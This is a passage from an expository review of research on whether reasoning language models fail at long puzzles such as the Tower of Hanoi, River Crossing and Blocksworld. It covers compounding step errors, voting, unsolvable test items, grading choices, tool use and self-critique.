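Lawsen estimates that each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write. At that rate, the full list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens for 8 disks, 10,230 for 10 and 40,950 for 12. The list for 13 disks takes about 82,000, which is over the limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

An earlier draft of Lawsen's comment put the limit much lower, at 6 or 7 disks, almost exactly where the collapse begins. Lawsen had assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step of their reasoning. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation and now concedes that the collapse comes "well before" the limit.

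Lawsen's remaining explanation is that models stop before they have to. When another person repeated the Hanoi test, some models wrote out part of the solution, then wrote that the pattern continued and that they would stop there to keep the answer from getting too long. Lawsen also asked four models for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models were nearly always right and used under 5,000 tokens, whereas listing the moves would take more than 300,000. Lawsen ran only a few trials, and this program appears in many textbooks. The result is good evidence that the models have learned the method, but it doesn't show that they could have worked it out themselves.

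Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move comes far too early for this explanation. With 8 disks it typically comes around move 40 or 50 of 255, when the model has written only about 500 tokens of its answer. With 10 disks it comes around move 100 of 1,023. A model that cut its answer short would leave a short list of legal moves. Cutting the answer short would not explain putting a large disk on a small one.

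Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation more directly by removing the long answer. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position, asked for only the next few moves, then sent a new request from the position it had reached. In 10 trials at each size from 3 to 10 disks, the model still failed consistently from about 8 disks up. It also wrote less per request on the puzzles it couldn't solve, even though no request called for a long answer. Neither result should have occurred if models gave up because the answer was too long.

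The researchers then had two copies of the model take turns, and performance got worse, with trouble starting at 4 disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal. They seem to have lost track of it, which is a different problem from making errors while carrying out a plan.

### Small errors over many moves

Asking for a few moves at a time shortens each answer but leaves the total number of moves the same, and all of them still have to be right. The chances multiply as they do for repeated attempts at one problem. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the step accuracy, independently of the other steps, it gets n steps right with probability

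P(success) = p^n.

To find the step accuracy that gives a model even odds, set p^n to 0.5, so that p = 0.5^(1/n). With 8 disks n is 255, and p must be about 99.73%. With 10 disks it must be about 99.93%. The last column of this table shows how a model with a fixed step accuracy of 99.73% would do:

| Disks | Moves | Step accuracy needed for even odds | Chance of success at 99.73% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
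| 5 | 31 | 97.79% | 92% |
| 6 | 63 | 98.91% | 84% |
| 7 | 127 | 99.46% | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 99.73% | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 99.86% | 25% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 99.93% | 6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 99.98% | about 0.001% |

Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. On a graph of success rate against number of disks, this looks like a collapse between 7 and 10 disks, even though the model's accuracy at each step stays the same. *The Illusion of Thinking* reports one pair of scores that fits this pattern well. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts at 8 disks and collapsed at 9. The score at 8 disks implies a step accuracy of 99.3%, which predicts a success rate of about 3% at 9 disks, or fewer than one success in 25 attempts.

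By the same formula, a small improvement in step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. When step accuracy p is close to 100%, a model has a 50% chance of completing about 0.69 / (1 − p) steps. That gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. The model could handle tasks ten times as long, but a test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point.

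The more recent *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi and attributes it to errors that compound as the solution gets longer. The paper covers models such as GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Kimi K2 Thinking.

But small errors can't explain the failures on short puzzles. If the formula applies at all, a model that solves fewer than 5% of 24-move Checker Jumping puzzles must have a step accuracy below about 88%. A model with accuracy that low is making serious mistakes about which moves to choose or what the row looks like. The same is true of River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Claude typically made its first error in that puzzle at move 4.

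### First errors that come too early

If every move has the same chance of error, the first error should come after the same number of moves on average, however many disks there are. Shojaee and colleagues report that Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. They consider this inconsistent with a model that applies one method throughout.

If each move has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 39% of attempts fail within 50 moves and 37% get past 100, so a single attempt at 12 disks will often fail sooner than one at 10. Averages vary much less. The average first error over 25 attempts should be near move 100, and it would fall below 50 in only about one in a thousand such sets.

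The results on small puzzles are stronger evidence against the constant-error explanation. If the first error with 8 disks comes around move 45 on average, about 2.2% of steps go wrong. A model with that error rate would solve the 5-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only half the time, but Claude solved it almost every time. The first 31 moves with 8 disks also involve the same disks in the same order as the entire 5-disk solution, with two of the pegs swapped. So something about the larger puzzle makes errors more common in these early moves, and p^n doesn't explain why. The shorter reasoning traces may contribute, and so may a shortage of written-out solutions for large puzzles in the training text.

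Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness caused the collapse. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a few unlucky choices might ruin a long answer. When the researchers set DeepSeek-R1 to always take the most probable token, it collapsed at 8 disks instead of 9. Random choice therefore didn't cause the collapse and may have delayed it slightly.

This doesn't rule out accumulating errors, because a model's most probable token can also be wrong. A model whose most probable move is wrong in one position out of 200 will fail on long puzzles with or without randomness. Repeated attempts also add little evidence, because each size of the Tower of Hanoi has only one starting position, and without randomness a model would give much the same answer every time.

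Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, agree that p^n fits badly and propose a replacement. Their explanation involves attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens when a model produces the next one. They suggest that attention is slightly off for every token, that these small errors add up as the text gets longer, and that the model writes a wrong token only when the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of ways q in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

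accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²)),

where c is the length of the task. This curve stays near 100% for longer than p^n does and then falls faster. If both curves pass through 50% at 255 steps, the new one gives 94% at 127 steps and 16% at 511, compared with 71% and 25% for p^n. A model that almost never fails on 5 disks and soon afterwards almost always fails fits this shape better.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on the Tower of Hanoi by fixing the number of disks at 10 and asking for only the first c moves. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised list of moves would be useless. The prompt also explained how to work out which disk to move from the position of the last 1 in the move's binary number. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, and the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all became less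 accurate as c grew, in the way the formula predicts. Raju and Netrapalli attribute this decline to an accumulation of small errors rather than a failure of reasoning.

The fit alone is weak support for that conclusion. A flexible curve can fit many kinds of decline, and the researchers say a version of the formula with different assumptions about how the errors add up fits about as well. The formula also failed completely when Gemini 2.5 Pro did ordinary addition. The researchers suspected the model was switching between methods for numbers of different lengths, and when they made it use a single method, the formula worked again.

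An experiment with multiplication is more convincing. If the model errs because it attends to the wrong tokens, labelling each digit with its place should help. Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials, so that 349 becomes 3x² + 4x + 9. It then did better than before, and better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

### When the plan is supplied

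In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues attribute the failures Apple reported to execution rather than planning. They argue that the models already had the right plan, since the models followed it correctly for many moves.

To test execution alone, they used a task that requires no planning. The prompt gives a number between −99 and 99 for each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives one or more of the words and must add their numbers to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after those two words is 57. If "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) come next, the total becomes −39.

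Almost every model got the first step right. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller open models, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Models could look up a number or add two numbers almost perfectly when that was the entire task. Most of the errors came from keeping the total up to date while looking up new numbers.

The models also became less accurate per turn as they went on, whereas p^n assumes that accuracy stays constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but errors still made them worse. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They think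 it happens because models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which after a series of mistakes is another mistake.

Qwen3 models with thinking mode on did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because of their reinforcement learning, or because the software removes old reasoning traces from the conversation. Prompting Gemma 3 models to write out their steps did not remove the effect.

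Self-conditioning is a poor explanation for Apple's results, although some later work cites it as one. An answer to the Tower of Hanoi fails at its first wrong move, when the answer contains no earlier wrong moves for the model to imitate. The collapse also occurred in reasoning models, which seem least affected by self-conditioning. At most, failed attempts in the reasoning trace could have influenced the final answer.

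Written reasoning also greatly extended how far models could get in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

DeepSeek-R1 completed over 100 steps, while DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not complete four. By the p^n formula, GPT-5's result implies a step accuracy of about 99.99%, enough to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks about nine times out of ten. But adding is easier than moving disks, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups. The researchers acknowledge this, and found a similar benefit from written reasoning when models had to multiply a chain of matrices, where order matters.

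Step accuracy also depends on how the rules are laid out. In *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had models simulate finite-state machines, imaginary devices that are always in one of a fixed set of states and change state according to a list of rules. A typical rule is that the action "red" takes the machine from the state "cat" to the state "desk". They compared a machine with 40 states and 2 actions to one with 2 states and 40 actions, so both had 80 rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the 40-state machine for 50 steps without a mistake, but did so with the 2-state machine only about half the time.

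Two states were harder to keep track of than 40. Length can't explain the difference, since the number of steps and the number of rules were equal. Samiei and colleagues suspect that the difficulty lies in finding the right rule among 40 that look almost the same.

Another experiment gave the models two actions per turn instead of one. Accuracy collapsed when the models had to answer directly, but largely recovered when they could write down the state between the two actions. The paper says in its introduction that written reasoning doesn't prevent the collapse on more complex machines, but the only experiment it reports on this shows a large improvement.

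### A million correct moves

If models know the method and each move is easy, they should be able to solve much larger puzzles when something else catches their mistakes. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't write long reasoning traces. In each request, they gave the model a solution strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for only the next move and the resulting position. A program then put that position into the next request.

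For every move, the researchers collected several answers and accepted the first one to get three votes ahead of all others. They threw out answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because those were more likely to be wrong. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers happen to agree with each other, the right answer wins a race to lead by k votes with probability

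1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p at 99.9% and k at 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion steps. Without voting, a model with the same step accuracy would have almost no chance of completing even 10,000 steps without an error. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

Meyerson and colleagues also found that their estimate of step accuracy hardly changed as disks were added to the puzzle. Moves in a large puzzle are evidently no harder than moves in a small one when a model is asked for them one at a time. This suggests that the early errors in Apple's tests came from producing the moves within one long answer, although the models and prompts were different. It also suggests why Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked it for a few moves at a time. They took no votes and, it seems, put no strategy in the prompt, so the model had to work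 out its next moves from each new position.

The million-move solution does not show whether GPT-4.1-mini could find the strategy or keep track of the disks by itself. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy so that they could study execution separately from what they call insight, and they leave to philosophers the question of whether models really reason.

### Steps that go wrong every time

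Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that this holds for the Tower of Hanoi but not for Checker Jumping. They supplied a strategy, asked for one step at a time and banned tools. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step. On Checker Jumping, it almost never got most steps wrong, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour, it got a few wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 also had such steps with 15 checkers of each colour. The hard steps mostly differed between models, so they can't simply be the hardest positions in the puzzle.

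This pattern and a constant error rate can produce the same total score. With 11 checkers of each colour, the puzzle takes 143 moves. A model that gets each move right 98.6% of the time solves the puzzle about 13% of the time. So does a model that is perfect on 140 moves and has a 50% chance on each of the other three. Voting would fix nearly all of the first model's errors but wouldn't help the second model with those three moves.

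When o4-mini made an error on Checker Jumping, it had usually chosen the right move but written down the new row incorrectly. In the hardest positions it tended to leave out one checker from a long run of identical ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Monti and colleagues found similar miscounting of squares in their Sokoban corridors. On the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, o4-mini mostly erred by choosing the wrong move, even when the prompt included the strategy.

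Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is to have the model look ahead when the votes on a step disagree. The model writes out the next eight steps, starting from both the current position and the one before it, and the vote counts the versions of the disputed step in these longer answers. A model that regularly gets a step wrong when it starts there often gets it right when it starts earlier.

| o4-mini on Checker Jumping | 11 of each colour (143 moves) | 12 of each colour (168 moves) |
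|---|---|---|
| One answer per step | 14% | 0% |
| With voting | 76% | 16% |
| With voting and looking ahead | 100% | 56% |

Using lookahead, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 80% of its attempts at the puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour, which takes 323 moves. In Apple's tests the models collapsed at 24 moves. The later models are stronger, but they also had a much better strategy to follow than the search procedure in Apple's prompt. The strategy was to avoid positions from which the puzzle can no longer be solved, and it included a description of those positions. So Apple's finding that a supplied method doesn't help may not hold for methods that determine which move to make.

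### Whether execution is part of reasoning

Nearly everyone in this dispute now accepts that models make execution errors on long puzzles. They disagree about whether those errors are failures of reasoning.

The best case for saying no starts with how we judge people. A mathematician who divides one 500-digit number by another on paper will probably make a mistake, but no one would conclude that she can't reason. Nor would anyone say that a pocket calculator with enough digits reasons because it gets the answer right. Flawless execution is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reasoning. The repairs that worked on the Tower of Hanoi also support this view. Voting adds no new ideas about the puzzle, so if it can turn near-certain failure into a million correct moves, the model lacked reliability rather than understanding.

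The best case for saying yes is that planning requires execution. In the three-block problem, a solver that considers putting A on B first has to work out where the blocks will be four actions later to see that B is no longer free to move. A solver that loses track after a few imagined actions can't tell a good plan from a bad one, however well it understands the rules. A careful reasoner also checks its work. The mathematician could find her slip by rechecking the division. The models Apple tested had tens of thousands of unused tokens to check their moves, but they wrote less on the hardest puzzles.

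The second argument seems right about short stretches. Finding a plan usually means working out several actions ahead, and a model that can't do that reliably has a problem with reasoning. The argument is much less convincing for a thousand moves of a fixed routine, because hardly any planning requires working out that many steps without writing them down and checking them. The collapse at 8 or 10 disks is mostly evidence that the models of 2025 were unreliable over long stretches and bad at detecting it. Their failures on 24 moves of Checker Jumping are stronger evidence against their reasoning, since that puzzle requires looking ahead to avoid getting stuck.

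## Faulty problems, grading rules and permitted help

Some of the failures that Shojaee and colleagues at Apple first reported were on impossible puzzles. Their River Crossing set included puzzles in which six or more pairs of people had to cross in a boat that seats three. No plan can do this, and the grading program marked every answer as a failure. A perfect reasoner would also have failed, so these failures are no evidence about reasoning.

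### A boat with three seats

In River Crossing, a group of actors and their agents, one agent per actor, must cross from the left bank to the right. The boat can't cross empty. On either bank and in the boat, no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle is about 1,200 years old and was originally about jealous husbands and their wives. According to *River Crossing Problems* (Efimova, 2018), the smallest boat that works has two seats for up to three pairs, three seats for four or five pairs, and four seats for six or more pairs.

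Three seats are too few for six pairs. Once there are agents on both banks, every actor must be beside their own agent, so people can cross only as complete pairs unless all the agents on one bank leave together. A three-seat boat has room for one complete pair, so each trip to the right takes one pair over and each return brings one pair back. The crossing that first splits up the agents takes at most three of them to the right bank. A pair must then bring the boat back, because if all the agents come back instead, the split is undone. That leaves at most two agents on the right and at least four on the left. To finish, all the agents on the left must cross together, and four don't fit in the boat. With five pairs, only three agents are left to cross together, so they fit.

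A tester who had never seen this argument could have found the fault with a short program. Each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, which gives 2^13 = 8,192 positions. The program starts with everyone on the left, marks every position that one legal crossing can reach, and repeats this from each new position until it finds no more. If no marked position has everyone across, the puzzle has no solution. Only 380 of the positions obey the safety rule, so the search would take a fraction of a second.

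*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) extends Apple's River Crossing puzzles. It established which combinations had solutions and used a four-seat boat for groups of up to ten pairs.

Lawsen, whose reply to Apple drew attention to the fault, writes that models scored zero for recognising that the puzzles were unsolvable. But Lawsen doesn't count how often this happened, and a model that listed illegal moves would also have scored zero.

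### Three pairs and eleven crossings

The revised version of Apple's paper removes the unsolvable puzzles by stopping at five pairs. This doesn't change where the reported collapse occurs because, as Shojaee and colleagues point out, models were already failing with three pairs and a two-seat boat, which is solvable in 11 crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed this puzzle even though it almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves.

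This is Efimova's solution for three pairs, with small letters for the actors and capitals for their agents:

| Crossing | In the boat | Left bank afterwards | Right bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, to the right | a, b | c, A, B, C | a, b |
| 2, to the left | b | b, c, A, B, C | a |
| 3, to the right | b, c | A, B, C | a, b, c |
| 4, to the left | a | a, A, B, C | b, c |
| 5, to the right | B, C | a, A | b, c, B, C |
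| 6, to the left | c, C | a, c, A, C | b, B |
| 7, to the right | A, C | a, c | b, A, B, C |
| 8, to the left | b | a, b, c | A, B, C |
| 9, to the right | a, c | b | a, c, A, B, C |
| 10, to the left | a | a, b | c, A, B, C |
| 11, to the right | a, b | nobody | everybody |

The sixth crossing is difficult because two of the four people who have made it across have to go back. A solver that always tries to get more people to the right bank will get stuck there.

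Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models did badly because the web has few examples with more than two pairs. That seems doubtful for three pairs. Efimova notes that researchers have used such puzzles to illustrate AI methods since the early 1960s, including a closely related one with three missionaries and three cannibals. Efimova also shows how to turn a solution of either puzzle into a solution of the other. The story about actors and agents may still have made a familiar puzzle harder to recognise.

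Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test on solvable puzzles only, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and ten attempts at each. The model had little trouble with two-seat boats, which suggests that the failure on three pairs was a weakness of particular models and not of reasoning models in general. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. That sounds impressive, but a four-seat boat can take two pairs over and bring one back, again and again, until everyone is across after 197 crossings. The hardest puzzle for Gemini was five pairs with three seats, which has an 11-crossing solution but no such routine. (The paper explains this partly by saying that groups of more than five have more solutions with a three-seat boat. By the rule that the paper itself gives, they have none.)

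### Calling a problem impossible

Unsolvable problems can be useful if the tester includes them on purpose and counts "impossible" as the right answer. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview this way on 100 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, adding a condition to each goal that made it unreachable. In the three-block problem, for example, the goal already has A on B and B on C, so adding C on A would require the blocks to form a loop. The prompt gave the rules in PDDL, under which A does not count as being on B if another block lies between them.

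| | Plain names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable problems: model says "impossible" | 27% | 16% |
| Unsolvable problems: model gives an empty plan | 19% | 5% |
| Unsolvable problems: model gives a full plan | 54% | 79% |
| Solvable problems: model says "impossible" | 0% | 11.5% |

The researchers counted empty plans as wrong, because an empty plan is correct only when the goal already holds. Some empty plans may have been a clumsy way of indicating that no plan exists, but even if all of them were, o1-preview would have identified fewer than half of the unsolvable problems. Earlier models almost never labelled a problem unsolvable.

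With random strings, the last row of the table, o1-preview answered "impossible" for 16% of the unsolvable problems and 11.5% of the solvable ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On those problems, "impossible" may have meant little more than that the model had failed to find a plan.

*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) describes the same mistake in a later model. When OpenAI's o4-mini had to solve River Crossing without tools, it sometimes concluded that solvable puzzles, such as five pairs with a three-seat boat, were logically impossible. Simply giving full marks for "impossible" on Apple's six-pair puzzles would therefore have been unfair, because a model that calls every hard puzzle impossible would have scored 100% on them. A fair test mixes solvable and unsolvable problems that look alike. It also needs a different grading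 method, because a validator that runs plans cannot confirm that no plan exists.

### Instructions that don't match the grading

A test's instructions can also differ from its grading rule. In Apple's original blocks puzzle, the instructions were to use the fewest moves, but the checker accepted any valid plan. Lawsen objects that this made the problem needlessly hard for a model that followed the instructions.

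The objection is fair, but it is unclear how much the wording mattered. Lawsen relies on the standard result that near-shortest plans are easy to find but shortest plans are not. That result assumes a table with room for every block. Apple's version has only three stacks and starts with two of them full, so a solver can't use the easy method of spreading all the blocks out. The revised paper still reports a collapse on this puzzle, even though its prompt no longer asks for the shortest plan.

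Apple's original prompt for Checker Jumping also asked for the minimum number of moves, but this ruled out no solutions because they all have the same length. Checkers never move backwards, and each red checker has to pass each blue one exactly once, by a jump. With n checkers of each colour, that makes n² jumps. The remaining distance takes 2n slides, for a total of n² + 2n moves.

### Getting the plan out of the answer

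Before a validator can run a plan, a program has to find the plan in the model's answer. Apple's program searched for lists of moves in a set format, deleted comments and tidied up small differences in notation. The researchers analysed only the answers in the requested format.

Leaving out badly formatted answers changes what a score measures. Suppose a model gives 25 answers, of which 15 are right, 5 are wrong and 5 are in the wrong format. It scores 60% if the badly formatted answers count as failures and 75% if the tester leaves them out. The 60% score partly measures whether the model follows formatting instructions, so the 75% score is a closer measure of its ability to solve the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues describe 25 samples per puzzle size, but one of their scores for DeepSeek-R1 on the Tower of Hanoi is 18.2%, which can't come from exactly 25 answers because each would be worth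 4 percentage points.

O1-preview didn't always follow the format that Valmeekam and colleagues asked for, so they had GPT-4o-mini translate its plans into PDDL and used a small program to remove any stray symbols. GPT-4 and other earlier models did not get this help and had to produce the right format themselves.

A translating model could repair a bad plan by adding a step that the first model had left out. I doubt that GPT-4o-mini often did this for o1's plans, because on its own it solved only 53 of the 600 Blocksworld problems and none of the renamed ones. It could more easily have damaged a few good plans. A tester can check for both repairs and damage by comparing a sample of translations with the original answers by hand.

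### With or without a worked example

Whether a prompt should include a solved example seems like a minor choice, but it moved some scores by more than 15 percentage points. These are the numbers of plain Blocksworld problems, out of 600, that Valmeekam and colleagues report for seven models:

| Model | One worked example | No example |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 346 | 329 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 289 | 356 |
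| Llama 3.1 405B | 284 | 376 |
| GPT-4 | 206 | 210 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 138 | 241 |
| Llama 3 70B | 76 | 205 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 68 | 3 |

Removing the example reversed the order of the top three models. Most models did better without it, perhaps because an example consisting only of a problem and its plan encouraged them to start listing actions at once, but Gemini 1 Pro did much worse. On Mystery Blocksworld the example usually helped, raising GPT-4 from 1 solved problem to 26, but it lowered o1-preview's score from 52.8% to 41.6%.

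Every prompt affects how well a model scores, and a single prompt can make a model look much weaker than it is. Testers who want to know what a model can do should try several prompts and report them all.

### Answering at once

Testers also decide how much help a model may use while it works. The kinds of help leave different work for the model:

| Permitted help | What the model still has to do |
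|---|---|
| None | Choose each action without any written working |
| Written reasoning | Find the plan and keep track of the state in its own text |
| Notes in a file | Decide what to record and when to read it again |
| Code | Choose a method and describe the problem correctly |
| A checker | Produce a plan that passes, possibly after several tries |

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. When a model must answer at once, a calculation in which every step needs the result of the previous one must therefore fit into those layers, however large the problem is. In a model with 100 layers, the chain of dependent steps behind the first word of an answer can be only about 100 layers long. Written reasoning relaxes this limit because each token the model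 writes becomes input for the next pass. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the chain can be up to 100,000 layers long.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, and separately Guhao Feng and colleagues, proved formal versions of this idea. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) summarises one such result, that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do some tasks only if it writes out intermediate steps. One such task is tracking five cups as someone repeatedly swaps them. The proof assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of problems in complexity theory, are different, as most computer scientists believe. Roughly, TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, while NC¹ allows the depth to grow slowly with problem size.

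These theorems lead us to expect direct answers to fail on large planning problems. They don't explain why GPT-4 failed with three to five blocks, since a large network may well have enough layers for problems that small. Also, writing out the state after every action barely raised its score. The theorems describe what some network of a given depth could compute, but training may not produce that network.

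Written reasoning also has limits. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested leading models on tasks in which one wrong step ruins the answer. Accuracy fell from 78% at 10 steps to 34% at 30 and below 10% at 50. If each step had stayed as reliable as in the 10-step tasks, accuracy would have been about 47% at 30 steps and 29% at 50, so the steps themselves became less reliable. Guo and colleagues conclude that models lose track of the state somewhere between 19 and 31 steps and should hand such work to a tool. That can't be a general limit, because GPT-5 added more than 2,000 numbers in a row in tests by Sinha and colleagues. It may hold for the puzzles in the study, which a simple search program solves in under a tenth of a second.

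### Notes and code

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, tested three ordinary models and their reasoning counterparts on Apple's puzzles with two kinds of tool, a Python interpreter and a scratchpad for storing notes outside the answer. With tools, the reasoning models did better than the ordinary ones across puzzle sizes, whereas Apple had found no such advantage on the smallest and largest puzzles. Both kinds of model had the same tools, so the reasoning models must have made better use of them.

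Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, and o4-mini on River Crossing puzzles with two to five pairs, giving both models a Python interpreter. Both solved every puzzle, usually by writing the kind of exhaustive search that would have exposed Apple's faulty puzzles. When o4-mini could only write text, it failed with five pairs and sometimes called the puzzle impossible. Comparison with Apple's results is less direct, because the three-pair puzzle in this test had a three-seat boat and Apple's had a two-seat boat.

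The two models behaved differently at 20 pairs with a four-seat boat. This puzzle has 2^41 positions, more than two trillion, and both models looked for a shortcut instead of searching them all. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a plausible but wrong rule, ran it, and presented the resulting list of illegal moves as the solution. The first idea o4-mini had was also wrong, but it simulated its plan, found the error, switched to moving people in complete pairs, and tested the new plan before answering.

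An exhaustive search was still possible. The pairs are interchangeable, so a program only needs to count the actors and agents on each bank. Counted this way, 20 pairs have only 122 safe positions under Efimova's classification. Neither model seems to have identified this simplification, and Khan and colleagues accept GPT-4o's conclusion that exhaustive search was infeasible.

Their evidence comes from a few recorded conversations, so it shows that o4-mini can correct itself in this way but not how often it does. They conclude that Apple measured the effect of a restrictive interface and propose testing every model with and without tools.

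### Checkers and self-criticism

Without directly helping a model find a plan, a checker can reject bad ones and let the model try again. Kambhampati favours this arrangement, but in his 2023 column for Communications of the ACM he doubted that models could check plans themselves, and saw no reason to assume they were better at verifying plans than at producing them.

Early results supported him. In a study from his group, GPT-4 solved 40% of a set of Blocksworld problems alone, 55% when it criticised its own plans and 87% when an outside validator checked them. On Mystery Blocksworld, self-criticism lowered its score from 4% to zero.

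Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results with models from October 2024. They first prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro with 16 solved examples, and it wrote a plan. A second prompt gave the same model the rules and its plan, and told it to go through the actions in order, check the preconditions of each and write down the resulting state. If the model marked the plan wrong, it tried again with the failed plan and the criticism in its prompt, up to ten times.

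| Who checked the plans | Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (first plan counts) | 49.8% | 22.3% |
| The model | 85.5% | 35.2% |
| The model, by majority vote of five checks | 89.3% | 37.8% |
| An outside validator | 91.5% | 37.3% |

With voting, the model was almost as useful a checker as the validator. A similar method raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 68% to 89.5% and GPT-4o's from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve on Blocksworld. Most of the method's failures occurred because the model approved a bad plan, and it rarely rejected a good one.

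With the outside validator checking its plans, Gemini solved 91.5% of Blocksworld problems within eleven attempts. If each attempt had an independent 49.8% chance of success, it would have solved more than 99.9%. The lower figure means that Gemini kept failing on certain problems. On Mystery Blocksworld, it left more than 60% of problems unsolved even with perfect checking, so its main difficulty there was finding valid plans, not recognising them.

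The benefit of self-criticism depended heavily on the wording of the checking prompt. On a separate set of 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks, self-criticism raised the score from about 56% to 79.5%. When Bohnet and colleagues removed the rules from the prompt, the score fell to 74.4%. It fell to 64.0% when they also removed the three-step checking procedure. When the prompt also stopped telling the model to verify each action and asked only for a step-by-step check of the plan, the score was 57.5%, hardly better than without self-criticism.

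### Who did the reasoning

Kambhampati warns that a person who keeps prompting a model may be doing its reasoning for it. He compares this to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The horse was watching its questioner, who unknowingly relaxed when it reached the right number. A person who knows the answer can give it away in much the same way, by asking a model to "think again" after every wrong plan and stopping after the right one.

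He suggests asking whether the prompting is automatic, who certifies the final answer, and whether the prompts add knowledge about the problem. The self-criticism study does well on all three. A program sent the prompts, the model decided when to stop, and the validator only graded the final plan. People wrote the checking procedure, and the model needed it, but the procedure only states what makes a plan valid and gives no hint about how to solve any particular problem. The result is good evidence that Gemini 1.5 Pro could check short plans, an ability that Kambhampati had seen no reason to expect.

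An outside checker adds to a model's success, but often only a little. With three blocks there are 18 possible actions, so there are about 34 million sequences of six actions, and only one of them solves the three-block problem. A program that guessed at random would succeed within eleven tries about once in three million runs, so a model that succeeds within eleven tries does so almost entirely through its own proposals. The checker contributes more if the model may try thousands of times, or if the checker explains what is wrong with each plan. A score obtained with a checker should therefore be reported with the number of tries and the kind of feedback.

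Whether to let models write code is a harder question. Shojaee and colleagues oppose tools because they use the puzzles to study how models reason. If a model writes a search program, the computer does the searching and keeps track of every position, which is the work the test was supposed to examine. Lawsen replies, as do Khan and colleagues, that choosing and writing the right program is itself reasoning. People don't think less of an engineer for using a computer. Humans wrote the classical planners and consider that an achievement, so a model that writes its own small planner has achieved something by the same standard.

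Both sides are right, because the two kinds of test measure different abilities. Tests that ban code show whether a model can track a changing state in its own text, while tests that allow it show whether the model can turn a set of rules into a method. The reply is weakest for problems with a standard textbook program, such as the Tower of Hanoi, because the model may only be recalling it. It is stronger for problems with unfamiliar rules, though code doesn't make those easy. In earlier examples, GPT-5-mini gave a planner a corridor of the wrong length, and Qwen3.5-27B misdescribed planning problems in its programs.

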